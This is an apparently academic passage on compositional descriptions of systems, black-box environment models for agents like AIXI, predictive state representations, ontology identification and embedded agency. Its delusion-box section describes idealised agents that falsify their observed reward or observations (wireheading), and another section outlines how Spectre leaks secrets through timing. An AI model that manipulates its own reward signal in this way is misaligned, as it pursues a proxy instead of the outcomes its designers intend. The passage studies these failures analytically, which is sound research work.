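No rule can therefore calculate the output of a looped network from the input-output relation of the part inside the loop, because it would have to produce two different answers from the same relation. Brock contrasts this with an earlier example by Keller, in which a merge receives a 5 and its output returns to it with 1 added. A naive rule allows the output 6 5, although the 6 exists only because the merge has already sent the 5. Keller's example shows only that the naive rule is wrong, since a better rule might exclude the impossible output.

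The anomaly can also occur without a merge. *Relational Semantics of Non-Deterministic Dataflow* (Hildebrandt, Panangaden and Winskel, 1997) describes two automata. The first sends a token, waits for a token, and then sends another. The second either sends one token and stops, or waits for a token and then sends two. If observers may stop watching at any time, they can see zero or one token from either automaton without input, and zero, one or two with input. But when each automaton receives its own output as input, only the first can produce two tokens. The second either stops after one or waits forever for a token that only it could send. James Russell (1989) likewise found that input-output relations can fail for networks whose only source of nondeterminism is a choice between finitely many alternatives.

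### How much a description must record

A way of describing systems is *compositional* if the descriptions of the parts determine the description of the whole. Kahn's functions are compositional for determinate networks, but input-output relations are not compositional when networks can be nondeterminate.

Brock solves this by adding causes. A *scenario* consists of an input sequence, an output sequence, and arrows from each value to the later values that depend on it. When the unbuffered network outputs 1 5, the 1 can depend on the left input alone. In the buffered network, the 1 also depends on the 5 from the right input, because the last process holds the 1 until the 5 arrives. With the loop connected, that 5 would also depend on the 1. Brock's rules exclude such circular dependence, so they correctly exclude 1 5 as an output of the looped buffered network.

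*A fully abstract trace model for dataflow and asynchronous networks* (Jönsson, 1994) uses traces that list inputs and outputs in a single sequence. The unbuffered network has the trace "receive 1 on the left, send 1, receive 5 on the right, send 5", but the buffered network doesn't, because it can't send the 1 before it has received the 5. A loop can return a value only after the network has sent it, and the traces contain exactly this information about order.

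Recording too much, such as the complete wiring of the network, is an easy way to make a description compositional. Brock criticizes a model by Park for this. Park inserts placeholder values to mark when a process sends nothing. A process that passes its input on unchanged then has a different description from two such processes in a row, although replacing one with the other never changes a network's input-output relation.

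In *A Fully Abstract Semantics for Data Flow Nets*, Kok gives a criterion for how much a description should record. A description is *fully abstract* if two networks have the same description exactly when they produce the same input-output relation inside every larger network. Input-output relations record too little to meet this criterion, since they give the unbuffered and buffered networks the same description. Park's placeholders record too much, so some networks that produce the same relation inside every larger network get different descriptions.

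According to Hildebrandt and colleagues, Jönsson's traces are fully abstract for dataflow networks with a fair merge, and Kok independently developed an equivalent model. Russell extended the result to networks with only the weaker kind of choice.

Traces are enough here, though they were not enough for the vending machines, because a dataflow process must accept any value on any input channel at any time. Hildebrandt and colleagues call this property *receptivity*. A vending machine can refuse a button press, but a receptive process never refuses an input, so an observer has no refusals to discover.

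### Same instructions, different timing

Full abstraction is always relative to what observers can see, and none of the observers of these networks had a clock. An observer with a clock can distinguish processors that are equivalent under the usual specification.

A processor's *instruction set architecture* specifies how each instruction changes the memory and registers, but not how long it takes. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) models the architecture as a machine that executes one instruction per step. It models the processor as a machine with a larger state, including caches and predictors, that advances one clock cycle per step. The processor implements the architecture correctly if its memory and registers go through the states the architecture specifies as instructions finish, with no other changes in between.

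Reineke's example processor takes 32 cycles to divide two numbers, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A processor without this shortcut would be equally correct. But someone who can time a division on the processor with the shortcut can tell whether the divisor is one of those two values, which is a problem if the divisor is secret.

Spectre, an attack made public in 2018, exploited a less obvious difference. Many processors use *speculative execution*: they predict the result of a test and continue before the result is available. Suppose a program checks that an index lies within an array, reads the array at that index, and uses the value as the address for another read. If an attacker supplies an index beyond the end of the array, the processor may perform both reads before the check has finished. It then undoes their effects on memory and registers, as the architecture requires. But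 the second read may have brought a block of memory into the cache, and which block depends on the secret value from the first read. Later reads from that block are faster, so the attacker can infer the secret by timing them. An analysis based only on the architecture would find no leak, because in the prescribed execution the program never reads the secret.

Programmers could look for such leaks if they knew the full design of the processor, but manufacturers don't publish enough detail, and the next design might leak in a new way. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed a framework for specifying what hardware may leak to an attacker. In Reineke's formulation, a *leakage contract* assigns to each state of the architecture the information that the next instruction may expose. Executing a program according to the architecture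 then gives a *contract trace*, the sequence of everything it may expose. A processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and s′ with the same contents in the caches and other hidden components,

contract trace of s = contract trace of s′ implies attacker's view of s = attacker's view of s′.

The processor with the division shortcut satisfies the contract "division exposes its divisor". It also satisfies the stronger contract "division exposes only whether its divisor is 0 or 1". It violates the contract "division exposes only the number being divided", because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 gives equal contract traces, but the first division takes one cycle and the second takes 32.

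The programmer has to ensure that any two runs of the program that differ only in their secret data have equal contract traces. If the processor satisfies the contract, the attacker's views of the two runs are also equal, so the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. The contract adds leakage to the interface but keeps the caches and predictors hidden, and the hardware designer can change them as long as the contract still holds.

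The proof holds only if its assumption about the processor is true. Before Spectre, cryptographic programmers avoided branching on secrets, using them as memory addresses, or passing them to instructions with variable timing. Reineke treats these rules as a leakage contract, which speculative processors turned out to violate. Researchers have so far verified contracts only for relatively simple open-source processors. For commercial chips they rely on testing, which has found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. A contract also covers only the attacker it describes. Protecting against an attacker who measures power consumption instead of time requires a separate contract, and researchers have verified one for a small processor called Ibex.

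### Why taking turns makes behaviour compose

The usual model of an agent and its environment avoids the Brock–Ackerman anomaly because the two take strict turns. Let π(a | h) be the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a after history h, and let μ(o | ha) be the probability that the environment then returns observation o. The probability of a history with two rounds is

P(a₁o₁a₂o₂) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂),

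and each further round adds one factor for the agent and one for the environment. The formula contains no internal states. If two agents have the same policy, they therefore produce the same probabilities in every environment of this kind, however they work inside. An input-output relation for a dataflow network omits whether an output came before or after a given input. When agent and environment take turns, the position in the history settles this, since the second action always comes after the first observation and before the second.

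Taking turns can also make refusals visible in the policy. Suppose a vending machine must respond to every button press with either a drink or a red light. If the committed machine selects each drink half the time, pressing "coffee" after paying gives coffee with probability 1/2, compared with 1 for the open machine. The two machines therefore have different policies, and a customer can estimate the difference by paying and pressing "coffee" many times.

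The formula describes a single run, so it does not cover an experimenter who saves an agent's state and restarts it several times. The two machines with the brew button would have the same policy if they produced tea and coffee with the same probabilities, but an experimenter could still tell them apart by saving their states after the coin flip and restarting them from there.

The formula also assumes that the agent and the environment share no hidden source of randomness. Suppose each reports "heads" or "tails" according to the same hidden coin flip. Tested separately, each reports heads half the time, so the formula gives a probability of 1/4 that both report heads, but the actual probability is 1/2. An environment that can read the agent's code, including the seed of its random number generator, can produce the same kind of mismatch.

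The guarantee no longer holds if messages can arrive at any time. When several software agents exchange messages, one agent's reply may prompt another to write again. A rule that relates the messages an agent receives to the messages it sends does not determine whether it replies before or after the next message arrives. The two looped networks show that this timing can change the result. Two agents may therefore give identical results in every isolated test and still lead to different outcomes when they join the same group.

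Designers can restore the guarantee with a common clock. At each tick, every agent receives whatever has arrived and sends a message, which may be empty, much like the null actions in Russell and Subramanian's model. If the agents share no hidden source of randomness, the probability of a joint history is again a product, with one factor per agent per tick. The unbuffered and buffered networks then have different policies, because at some ticks one sends a value and the other sends nothing. But, as with Park's placeholders, an agent that replies one tick later counts as a different agent, even if no other agent would ever react to the delay. Jönsson's traces avoid this problem by recording the order of messages without the idle ticks, which is enough if no agent can measure how long the others take.

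## When is a black-box model of the environment enough?

When an agent and an environment take turns, the probability of a history depends only on their behaviours. Marcus Hutter built a theory of ideal agents on this arrangement in 2000. His agent, AIXI, starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, revises their probabilities as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, neither AIXI nor the intelligence measure based on it is computable, so AIXI serves as a theoretical upper limit for agents that people can build.

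AIXI's environments are black boxes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an environment as a function that gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions. A percept is an observation that may include a reward, and the formulas below write o for the whole percept. Suppose a utility function U assigns a number to every history h of m rounds. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then

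V(π, μ) = Σ P(h) · U(h),

where the sum runs over all these histories and P(h) contains one factor from the policy and one from the environment for each round.

Now let p and q be two environment programs with the same behaviour, so that p(o | ha) = q(o | ha) for every history h, action a and percept o. Write hₜ for the first t rounds of h. For every policy π and every utility function U,

P with p = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · p(oₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · q(oₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ) = P with q,

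and therefore V(π, p) = V(π, q).

One program might simulate every box and forklift in a warehouse, while another is a *lookup table*, which only stores an answer for every possible history. If their answers always agree, every policy has the same value in both, so the same policies are best in both.

The original AIXI maximizes a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter extend it to any *continuous* utility function over histories, which roughly means that two histories have nearly equal utilities if they agree for long enough. They show that an optimal policy exists for any such function. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. In their example, the agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in round t, and 0 if it never presses it. Pressing the button one round later always gives a higher utility, so no policy is optimal.

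The interface still carries assumptions about the world. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) lists some that AIXI takes from classical physics, including that chance follows ordinary probability theory and that there is an objective history.

### Programs as weights

AIXI does refer to programs in its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before any observation. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the prior for deterministic environments. A program q that is |q| bits long has weight 2^−|q|, and the weight of a history is

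ξ(h) = Σ 2^−|q|, summed over all programs q that would produce the observations in h in response to its actions.

We can group these programs by behaviour. Let W(β) be the total weight of all programs with behaviour β. Then ξ(h) is the sum of W(β) over the behaviours that fit h. Suppose a 20-bit program describes the lamp that stores one bit and a 23-bit program describes the lamp that counts to four. Together they contribute 2^−20 + 2^−23 to the same W(β). Moving part of this weight from one program to the other would not change any of AIXI's predictions or choices.

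The total weight on each class does affect AIXI's choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that a badly chosen prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well. For example, a prior can put most of its weight on environments that give no reward once the agent departs from some fixed policy. AIXI then keeps to this policy as long as it gets a moderate reward, even if another policy would get far more. A designer can describe this problem entirely in terms of weights on behaviours, without knowing how the weight is divided among the programs in each class.

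### Environments that stop responding

Some programs eventually run forever without producing another percept. No algorithm can remove all of them from the list of hypotheses, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing probability. It may be the chance that the interaction ends, which earlier work called the agent's death. Or it may represent ignorance, because the hypothesis doesn't predict what comes next.

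Their example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. Payments in round t count with weight 2^−t. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 has value

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

and always choosing action 2 has value

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If the end of the predictions means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by the worst continuation that the hypothesis leaves open. All payments in this environment are 1 or 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 in every later round. With action 2, the predictions stop after exactly n payments with probability 2^−(n+1), and the total is then 2 − 2^−n. The expected total is 4/3, so action 2 is better.

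Both calculations use the same numbers in the environment function, yet the preferred action changes. A behavioural model can handle this, but its interface has to specify whether a history can end. If it can, the utility function has to cover finite histories too. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to death.

### Nesov's equivalence class

Vladimir Nesov took the black-box view further in an online discussion in 2009. He proposed, by analogy with coalgebra, that an agent should treat its environment as the equivalence class of all things that behave the way the agent observes. He called this a maximal model, in contrast to a minimal one. The class includes every mechanism that fits the observations, not just the simplest. In his view, this dissolves the question of what the territory "really is".

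Another participant objected that people who adopted this view would lose interest in electricity, atoms and quarks. An agent could investigate reality further or declare the question dissolved and stop inquiring, and the objector asked why anyone would want to stop.

Nesov replied that the agent has preferences over the black boxes, so looking inside them may still be a good idea. Removing unobservable structure from the environment requires translating preferences about its parts into preferences about whole situations, which moves that structure into the preferences. He applied the same idea to an agent with several identical copies. The model has a single symbol for the situation of all the copies, so their number can matter only through the agent's preferences.

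The reply is convincing for electricity and atoms, because they affect what an agent can observe. Two black boxes may agree on everything an agent has seen so far and still differ in what a battery or an electron microscope would show. An agent that cares about the difference has a reason to build the microscope. The participants also discussed how to weight models that agree so far but diverge later, and one answer was to use AIXI's prior. Nesov wanted the weights to apply to observations and the effects of strategies, which is possible with the totals W(β).

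His claim about preferences is harder to assess because it covers facts no experiment will ever reveal. The vault example below shows how the translation works and what it requires.

### States made of predictions

A planner needs a summary of the past that it can update, because an equivalence class is too abstract to store and a complete history grows with every round. The planner usually tracks how likely each state of a hidden-state model is. Such a model has k states, with probabilities for moving between them and for producing each observation. Researchers call it a hidden Markov model if there are no actions to choose, and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) if there are.

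In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed summarising the history without hidden states, using predictions of what the agent would observe if it took certain actions. A *test* t is a sequence of future actions and observations. The prediction p(t | h) is the probability that these observations occur if the agent takes these actions after history h.

In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) arrange all the predictions in an infinite table, the *system-dynamics matrix*, with one row for each history and one column for each test. They treat the matrix as "the system itself" and models as ways of generating it. Each row contains the behaviour that remains after a history, as each state does in Rutten's final machine.

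The *rank* of the matrix is the smallest number of columns from which weighted sums can produce all the other columns. If the rank is k, there are k *core tests* whose predictions determine every other prediction. A planner needs to store only these k numbers. After it takes action a and observes o, it updates the prediction for each core test q by

p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h).

Both terms on the right are predictions for tests after the old history h, so the planner can calculate each as a weighted sum of the numbers it already has.

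The "float-reset" problem shows how this works. A system has five positions in a row and starts at the far right. "Float" moves it one position left or right with equal probability (at an end it may stay put) and always shows 0. "Reset" returns it to the far right and shows 1 only if it was already there. The five core tests ask whether a reset would show 1 immediately, or after one, two, three or four floats. At the start, their probabilities are

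1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375.

After a float, each prediction moves one place to the left, and the new last number, 0.3125, is a weighted sum of the old predictions. The planner never needs to refer to a position.

A POMDP with k states has a matrix of rank at most k. Each state has its own row of predictions, and the row for any history is an average of these k rows, weighted by how likely each state is. A planner that combines predictions by weighted sums therefore never needs more of them than there are hidden states. A planner that can use other formulas may need far fewer. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of n bits that the agent can rotate. The agent sees only one bit at a time, which it can also flip. A POMDP for this system needs 2^n states, but n + 1 predictions are enough.

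### The probability clock

A system may have a small rank and still have no finite hidden-state model at all. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, gives an example that he calls a "probability clock". It produces a sequence of the letters a and b, and every b returns it to its starting condition. Its future therefore depends only on t, the number of a's since the last b (or since the start). From the matrices that define the clock, the probability that the next letter is a works out as

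½ · (3 + sin(t + 1) + cos(t + 1)) / (3 + sin t + cos t),

with angles in radians.

| a's since the last b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of another a | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The probability rises and falls about once every six letters, but the pattern never repeats exactly, because a full turn is 2π radians and no whole number of radians makes up a whole number of turns.

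The rank of the clock is 3, so three numbers summarize any history. We can picture them as an arrow that starts at the origin. Each *a* turns the arrow by one radian around a fixed axis and halves its length, and each *b* returns it to its original direction. In a hidden Markov model with k states, the arrow for every history is a mixture of k fixed arrows, one per state, with no negative shares, so every arrow lies in a cone with at most k edges. Observing *a* must keep every arrow in the cone inside the cone. But repeated turns of one radian bring an arrow arbitrarily close to every direction around the axis, so the cone would have to be round. A cone with finitely many edges can't be round, so no finite hidden Markov model produces the clock.

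A hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can model the clock, since it can count the a's. Some clocks that repeat also need many hidden states. If each a turns the arrow by a hundredth of a circle, three numbers are still enough, but a hidden Markov model needs at least 100 states.

Singh and colleagues explain the difference by noting that hidden-state models update their state with probabilities, which can't be negative, while predictive models can use negative weights. However, the wrong weights can produce "probabilities" below zero, and Jaeger knew of no general way to check whether a given set of matrices avoids this. His published numbers for the clock work for turns of one radian, but they give negative probabilities for some other angles. He corrected the error twelve years later in *An improved probability clock* (2012), after Mingjie Zhao noticed it.

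Requiring a model to have a finite number of hidden states therefore excludes some systems that are easy to predict. Predictions also have a practical advantage because data can directly confirm or refute each one. Jaeger's learning method estimates a model by counting how often short sequences occur in the data and then solving linear equations.

Programmers use the same kind of interface to connect agents to simulated worlds. A reinforcement-learning environment typically has one function that starts a new episode and another that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. In *Towards an environment interface standard for agent platforms*, Behrens, Hindriks and Dix (2010) designed a common interface for several agent programming languages and aimed to treat environments "as much as black-boxes as possible". One of the existing interfaces they studied, from the language GOAL,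 has executeAction, sendPercepts and reset as its main functions. Their own interface connects agents to an elevator simulator and the video game Unreal Tournament 2004, among others, though these programs have little in common internally.

### A diamond in a vault

So far, utility has depended only on the history. But a designer may want an agent to keep a diamond in a vault, whether or not anyone looks inside.

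Suppose a sealed vault contains a diamond with probability 1/2. In each round, a sensor inside the vault turns on a green or a red light outside it. One colour means that the diamond is in the vault and the other means that it isn't, and the sensor is right 90% of the time. A button moves the diamond out of the vault if it is in, and into the vault if it is out. Nobody can open the vault or look up what the colours mean. In model G, green means that the diamond is in the vault, while in model R, red does.

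If we exchange the words "in" and "out" everywhere in model G, we get model R. Since the diamond is equally likely to start in either place, both models give every sequence of lights the same probability, whatever the agent does with the button. The models are behaviourally equivalent. But if the first light is green, the probability that the diamond is in the vault is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

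in model G, and 0.1 in model R. Suppose the agent sees one light, decides whether to press the button, and then stops.

| History | Diamond in the vault, model G | Diamond in the vault, model R |
|---|---|---|
| Green, no press | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Green, press | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Red, no press | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Red, press | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent should press the button after a red light in model G and after a green light in model R. The best policy for keeping the diamond in the vault therefore fails the invariance test, as does the probability that the diamond is in the vault. This does not contradict the proof about AIXI, in which U is a function of the history. Here the utility u is a function of the hidden state, equal to 1 if the diamond is in the vault at the end and 0 otherwise.

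A designer can convert u into a function of the history by taking its average over the hidden states:

U(h) = E[u | h].

The columns of the table are this function for the two models. For every policy, the average of u over all outcomes is the average of U over all histories:

E[u] = Σ P(h) · E[u | h] = Σ P(h) · U(h).

For this to help a planner, U must not depend on the policy. This holds if the policy chooses actions from the history alone. The policy's factors then appear in both the joint probability of the hidden state and the history and the probability of the history, so they cancel when we divide the first by the second.

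Once the designer has written U, the planner no longer needs the hidden state. In the vault example it can keep a single prediction, the probability p that the light would next be green if the agent left the button alone. In model G,

U = (p − 0.1) / 0.8,

and in model R,

U = (0.9 − p) / 0.8.

After a green light and no press, p is 0.82 in both models, which gives 0.9 for model G and 0.1 for model R.

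This is the translation Nesov described. The structure of the environment has moved into the preferences, where it remains only as the choice between two formulas. But the designer could not have used the behaviour to choose between them, because the behaviour is the same in both cases. To write U, the designer had to make a claim about how the sensor works, and so needed an ontological model.

More data would not help. If an agent starts with a probability of 3/4 for model G and 1/4 for model R, these probabilities never change, because the models always predict the lights equally well. After one green light, the probability that the diamond is in the vault is 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7. The split of weight between equivalent programs made no difference to the original AIXI, but it can determine which action is best for an agent with a goal about hidden states.

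A wider interface can remove the problem. If the agent could open the vault, "open the door and see the diamond" would be a test, and its probability would differ between the models after a green light. The designer could then define U(h) as the prediction for this test, without mentioning hidden states, and the agent would not have to open the door. A black-box model is therefore enough for a goal about an unobserved fact if the interface includes an experiment that would reveal it.

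### The delusion box

Designers who write a goal in terms of observations face another difficulty, because an agent may be able to control what it observes. Ring and Orseau model this with a *delusion box*, which every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. In each round the agent sends the box a program, which may leave observations unchanged or replace them with anything the agent chooses. Ring and Orseau consider four agents patterned on AIXI, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. They call their results "arguments" and do not claim to have proved theorems.

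The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximizes the reward it observes, which lies between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 in every round. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box once it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r), and possibly sooner. For r = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

The *goal-seeking agent* receives utility once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and each round of delay halves this utility. It can use the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition. If this takes 3 rounds and reaching the goal in the rest of the environment takes 10, the agent will use the box when it assigns a probability above 2^−7, or about 0.8%, to the box's existence.

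The *prediction-seeking agent* receives utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It can mispredict observations from a complex environment, so it programs the box to produce a simple, predictable sequence instead.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* receives more utility the more hypotheses its observations rule out. Observations that it programs the box to produce rule out no hypotheses about the environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows the true environment when it plans, will not consistently use the box. They expect the learning version to behave the same way.

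The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau also study environments that can alter the agent's code, where survival becomes a concern.

A behavioural model of the box and the environment behind it is enough to predict what each agent will do. The problem is in the utility functions, which reward certain observations regardless of what caused them. A history also contains the agent's actions, including the programs it sent to the box, so a utility function can distinguish a green light that came from the vault from one that the agent programmed. The function E[u | h] does this automatically if the model includes the box, because a green light that the agent programmed is no evidence about the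 diamond and so doesn't raise the agent's utility.

This is close to Hibbard's solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which defines utility in terms of a model that the agent learns from its observations and actions. The designer describes certain objects in advance, and the agent looks for matching objects in its learned model. Hibbard acknowledges that this requires assumptions about what the environment contains. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that the agent also needs an accurate model, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. It responds that an agent with such an inaccurate model would have far simpler problems than delusion.

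Matching a description to a learned model may be difficult even if the model is accurate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine scoring a system by how much diamond its environment contains, with "diamond" defined by the arrangement of its atoms. If the world model is an arbitrary program, it has no part labelled "carbon atom", and someone has to find out which patterns in its memory represent carbon. They call this the *ontology identification problem*. A lookup table with the same behaviour as an atomic simulation may contain no such patterns.

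### When the agent's model changes

A designer who solves this problem for one model may have to solve it again for the next. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its classical model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. It may predict its observations better, but it can no longer calculate its utility. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

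An agent such as AIXI avoids the crisis because its utility depends only on its percepts, and the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to make changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, one that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc instead translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. If both models have finitely many hidden states, he looks for a map φ that takes each new state to an old state, or to several with different probabilities. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of its old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. The pair is an approximate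 version of the bisimulations that relate two implementations of a stack.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that can move left or right in a corridor and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It first believes that the corridor has four positions and then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the ends of the long corridor with the ends of the short one and divided the middle position almost equally between the short corridor's two inner positions. The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

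The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. A designer could have written the utility function in terms of observations, and discovering a fifth position would not have affected it.

The vault is a harder case. Suppose the agent starts with model G, in which green means "in", and its designers then find the manual and learn that model R is correct. They replace the model and use de Blanc's method to translate the goal. He requires that the labels of states make no difference, so the method can compare the models only by their transitions and observations. It finds a perfect match by pairing "in" in model G with "out" in model R, because both make a green light likely. The translated utility function therefore gives 1 to the state in which the diamond is out of the vault. The agent still presses the button after every red light, but its model now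 correctly predicts that the vault will probably be empty.

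## What changes when the agent is part of the environment?

Every black-box model of an environment assumes that the agent affects the world only through its actions and that the world affects the agent only through its observations. The formula for the probability of a history expresses this assumption by using a fixed policy π. Observations can change which action π selects, but no event can replace π with another policy or falsify the history that π receives.

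A robot in a real warehouse can affect its surroundings, and be affected by them, in ways that bypass its wheels and camera. Its computer heats the room, a forklift may crush it, and a technician may edit its memory. An *embedded agent* is an agent modelled as part of the world it acts on, with no boundary between the two guaranteed by the formalism.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images. He can keep every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain because the game can't affect it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same material as the rest of that world and is smaller than it, so she can't store a complete model of it. The world may also contain copies of her. Alexei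 can compare what the game would return for each button, but Emmy's environment is "not of type 'function'" because it takes no action as input, and her decision is one of the facts in it.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two programs that can refer to each other's code.

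- **World:** if Agent returns 10, return 10. If Agent returns 5, return 5.
- **Agent:** spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if Agent returns 5, World returns x, and if Agent returns 10, World returns y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. On finding a proof with x greater than y, return 5. Otherwise, return 10.

Agent returns 5 if the search is long enough, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and return 10. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if Agent returns 5, World returns 5, and if Agent returns 10, World returns 0".

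1. Suppose P has a proof. Agent's search finds it, or finds another proof with x greater than y, and Agent returns 5.
2. World then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Agent does not return 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
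5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true here, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10, just as "if 7 is even, the lamp is lit" is true because 7 is not even. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof of such a statement a "spurious proof".

The online post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument may treat "P is provable" as if it meant "this particular search finds a proof". These claims do differ, since an agent that gives up early takes the $10. A rigorous version of the argument therefore has to refer throughout to proofs within the search limit. But the distinction is little help to a designer, who would expect a longer search to improve the decision rather than worsen it.

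Agent's design also favours the $5, because Agent returns 5 on finding a proof and 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider a second agent, which tries short proofs first and acts on the first one that gives the outcome of each action. This agent takes the $10, since the shortest proof derives the outcomes directly from World's code. But if a convoluted program that provably gives the same results replaces World, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that bypasses the program's code. Two world programs that respond identically to each action can therefore lead the same agent to different choices. This can't happen to a planner that evaluates policies by the environment's behaviour alone, as AIXI does.

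Agents that use probabilities run into a similar difficulty. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is 0, and the expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the expected payoff is defined but may not be sensible. Suppose an agent is almost sure that it will turn left, and believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Turning right then looks disastrous, and the agent may keep turning left for this reason alone.

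One remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it has some data on every action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* identifies the "chicken rule" as the counterpart for proof-based agents. Under this rule, an agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. A proof that Agent leaves the $10 would make Agent take the $10, so the formal system can no longer complete step 3. However, random trials show only what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, and the same action may have different consequences when the agent takes it as a rule.

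### Where the map from actions to outcomes comes from

The problem disappears if someone gives the agent a map f from actions to outcomes, with f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10. The agent compares the two values and takes the $10. It does not have to consider which action it will take, because f gives a value for both actions.

World takes no input and returns a single number, so it is not such a map. If Agent returns 5, World returns 5, and so does a program that always returns 5 without running Agent. But an agent that took the $10 would have received $10 in the first program and $5 in the second. No outside experiment can reveal this difference, because neither program has an input to vary. To find f, someone has to open the program, locate the agent and replace the agent with a variable. The map from actions to outcomes therefore fails the invariance test, and an embedded agent needs an ontological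 model to obtain it.

People who write down decision problems usually separate the agent from its environment without noticing. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if we can consider putting a different agent into a problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world can't observe how the world depends on it. The division may also be ambiguous. If two robots run Emmy's code and have had the same experiences, she could count one of them as herself or both. The same ambiguity arises in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor models the agent.

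People easily choose $10 over $5, even if they can only imagine taking the $5 by supposing they have gone blind. This absurd supposition is harmless because it concerns the worse option. A formal agent can come to believe something equally absurd about the better option, and Demski and Garrabrant know of no general account of what people do differently.

### An agent that the world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. In *space embedding*, the agent's code and memory are in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will run, which may be different. A separate computer with unlimited power still does the agent's calculations. In *space-time embedding*, the environment also does the calculations. Separate actions and observations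 are then unnecessary, because the environment can write anything directly into the agent's memory.

Let pₜ be the complete contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, including its program and its memory. The environment ρ gives the probability of each possible next content, given the contents so far. The value of a sequence of contents is

V(p₁…pₜ) = Σ ρ(pₜ₊₁ | p₁…pₜ) · [γₜ₊₁ · u(p₁…pₜ₊₁) + V(p₁…pₜ₊₁)],

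where the sum runs over all possible next contents, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the numbers γ determine how much each step counts. The best agent is

p\* = the program p₁ with the highest V(p₁), among all programs of at most l bits.

This formula has no separate factor for the policy, unlike the formula for the probability of a history. The limit l applies only to the initial program and represents the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. After the first step, the environment determines how large the agent can grow and how much it can compute.

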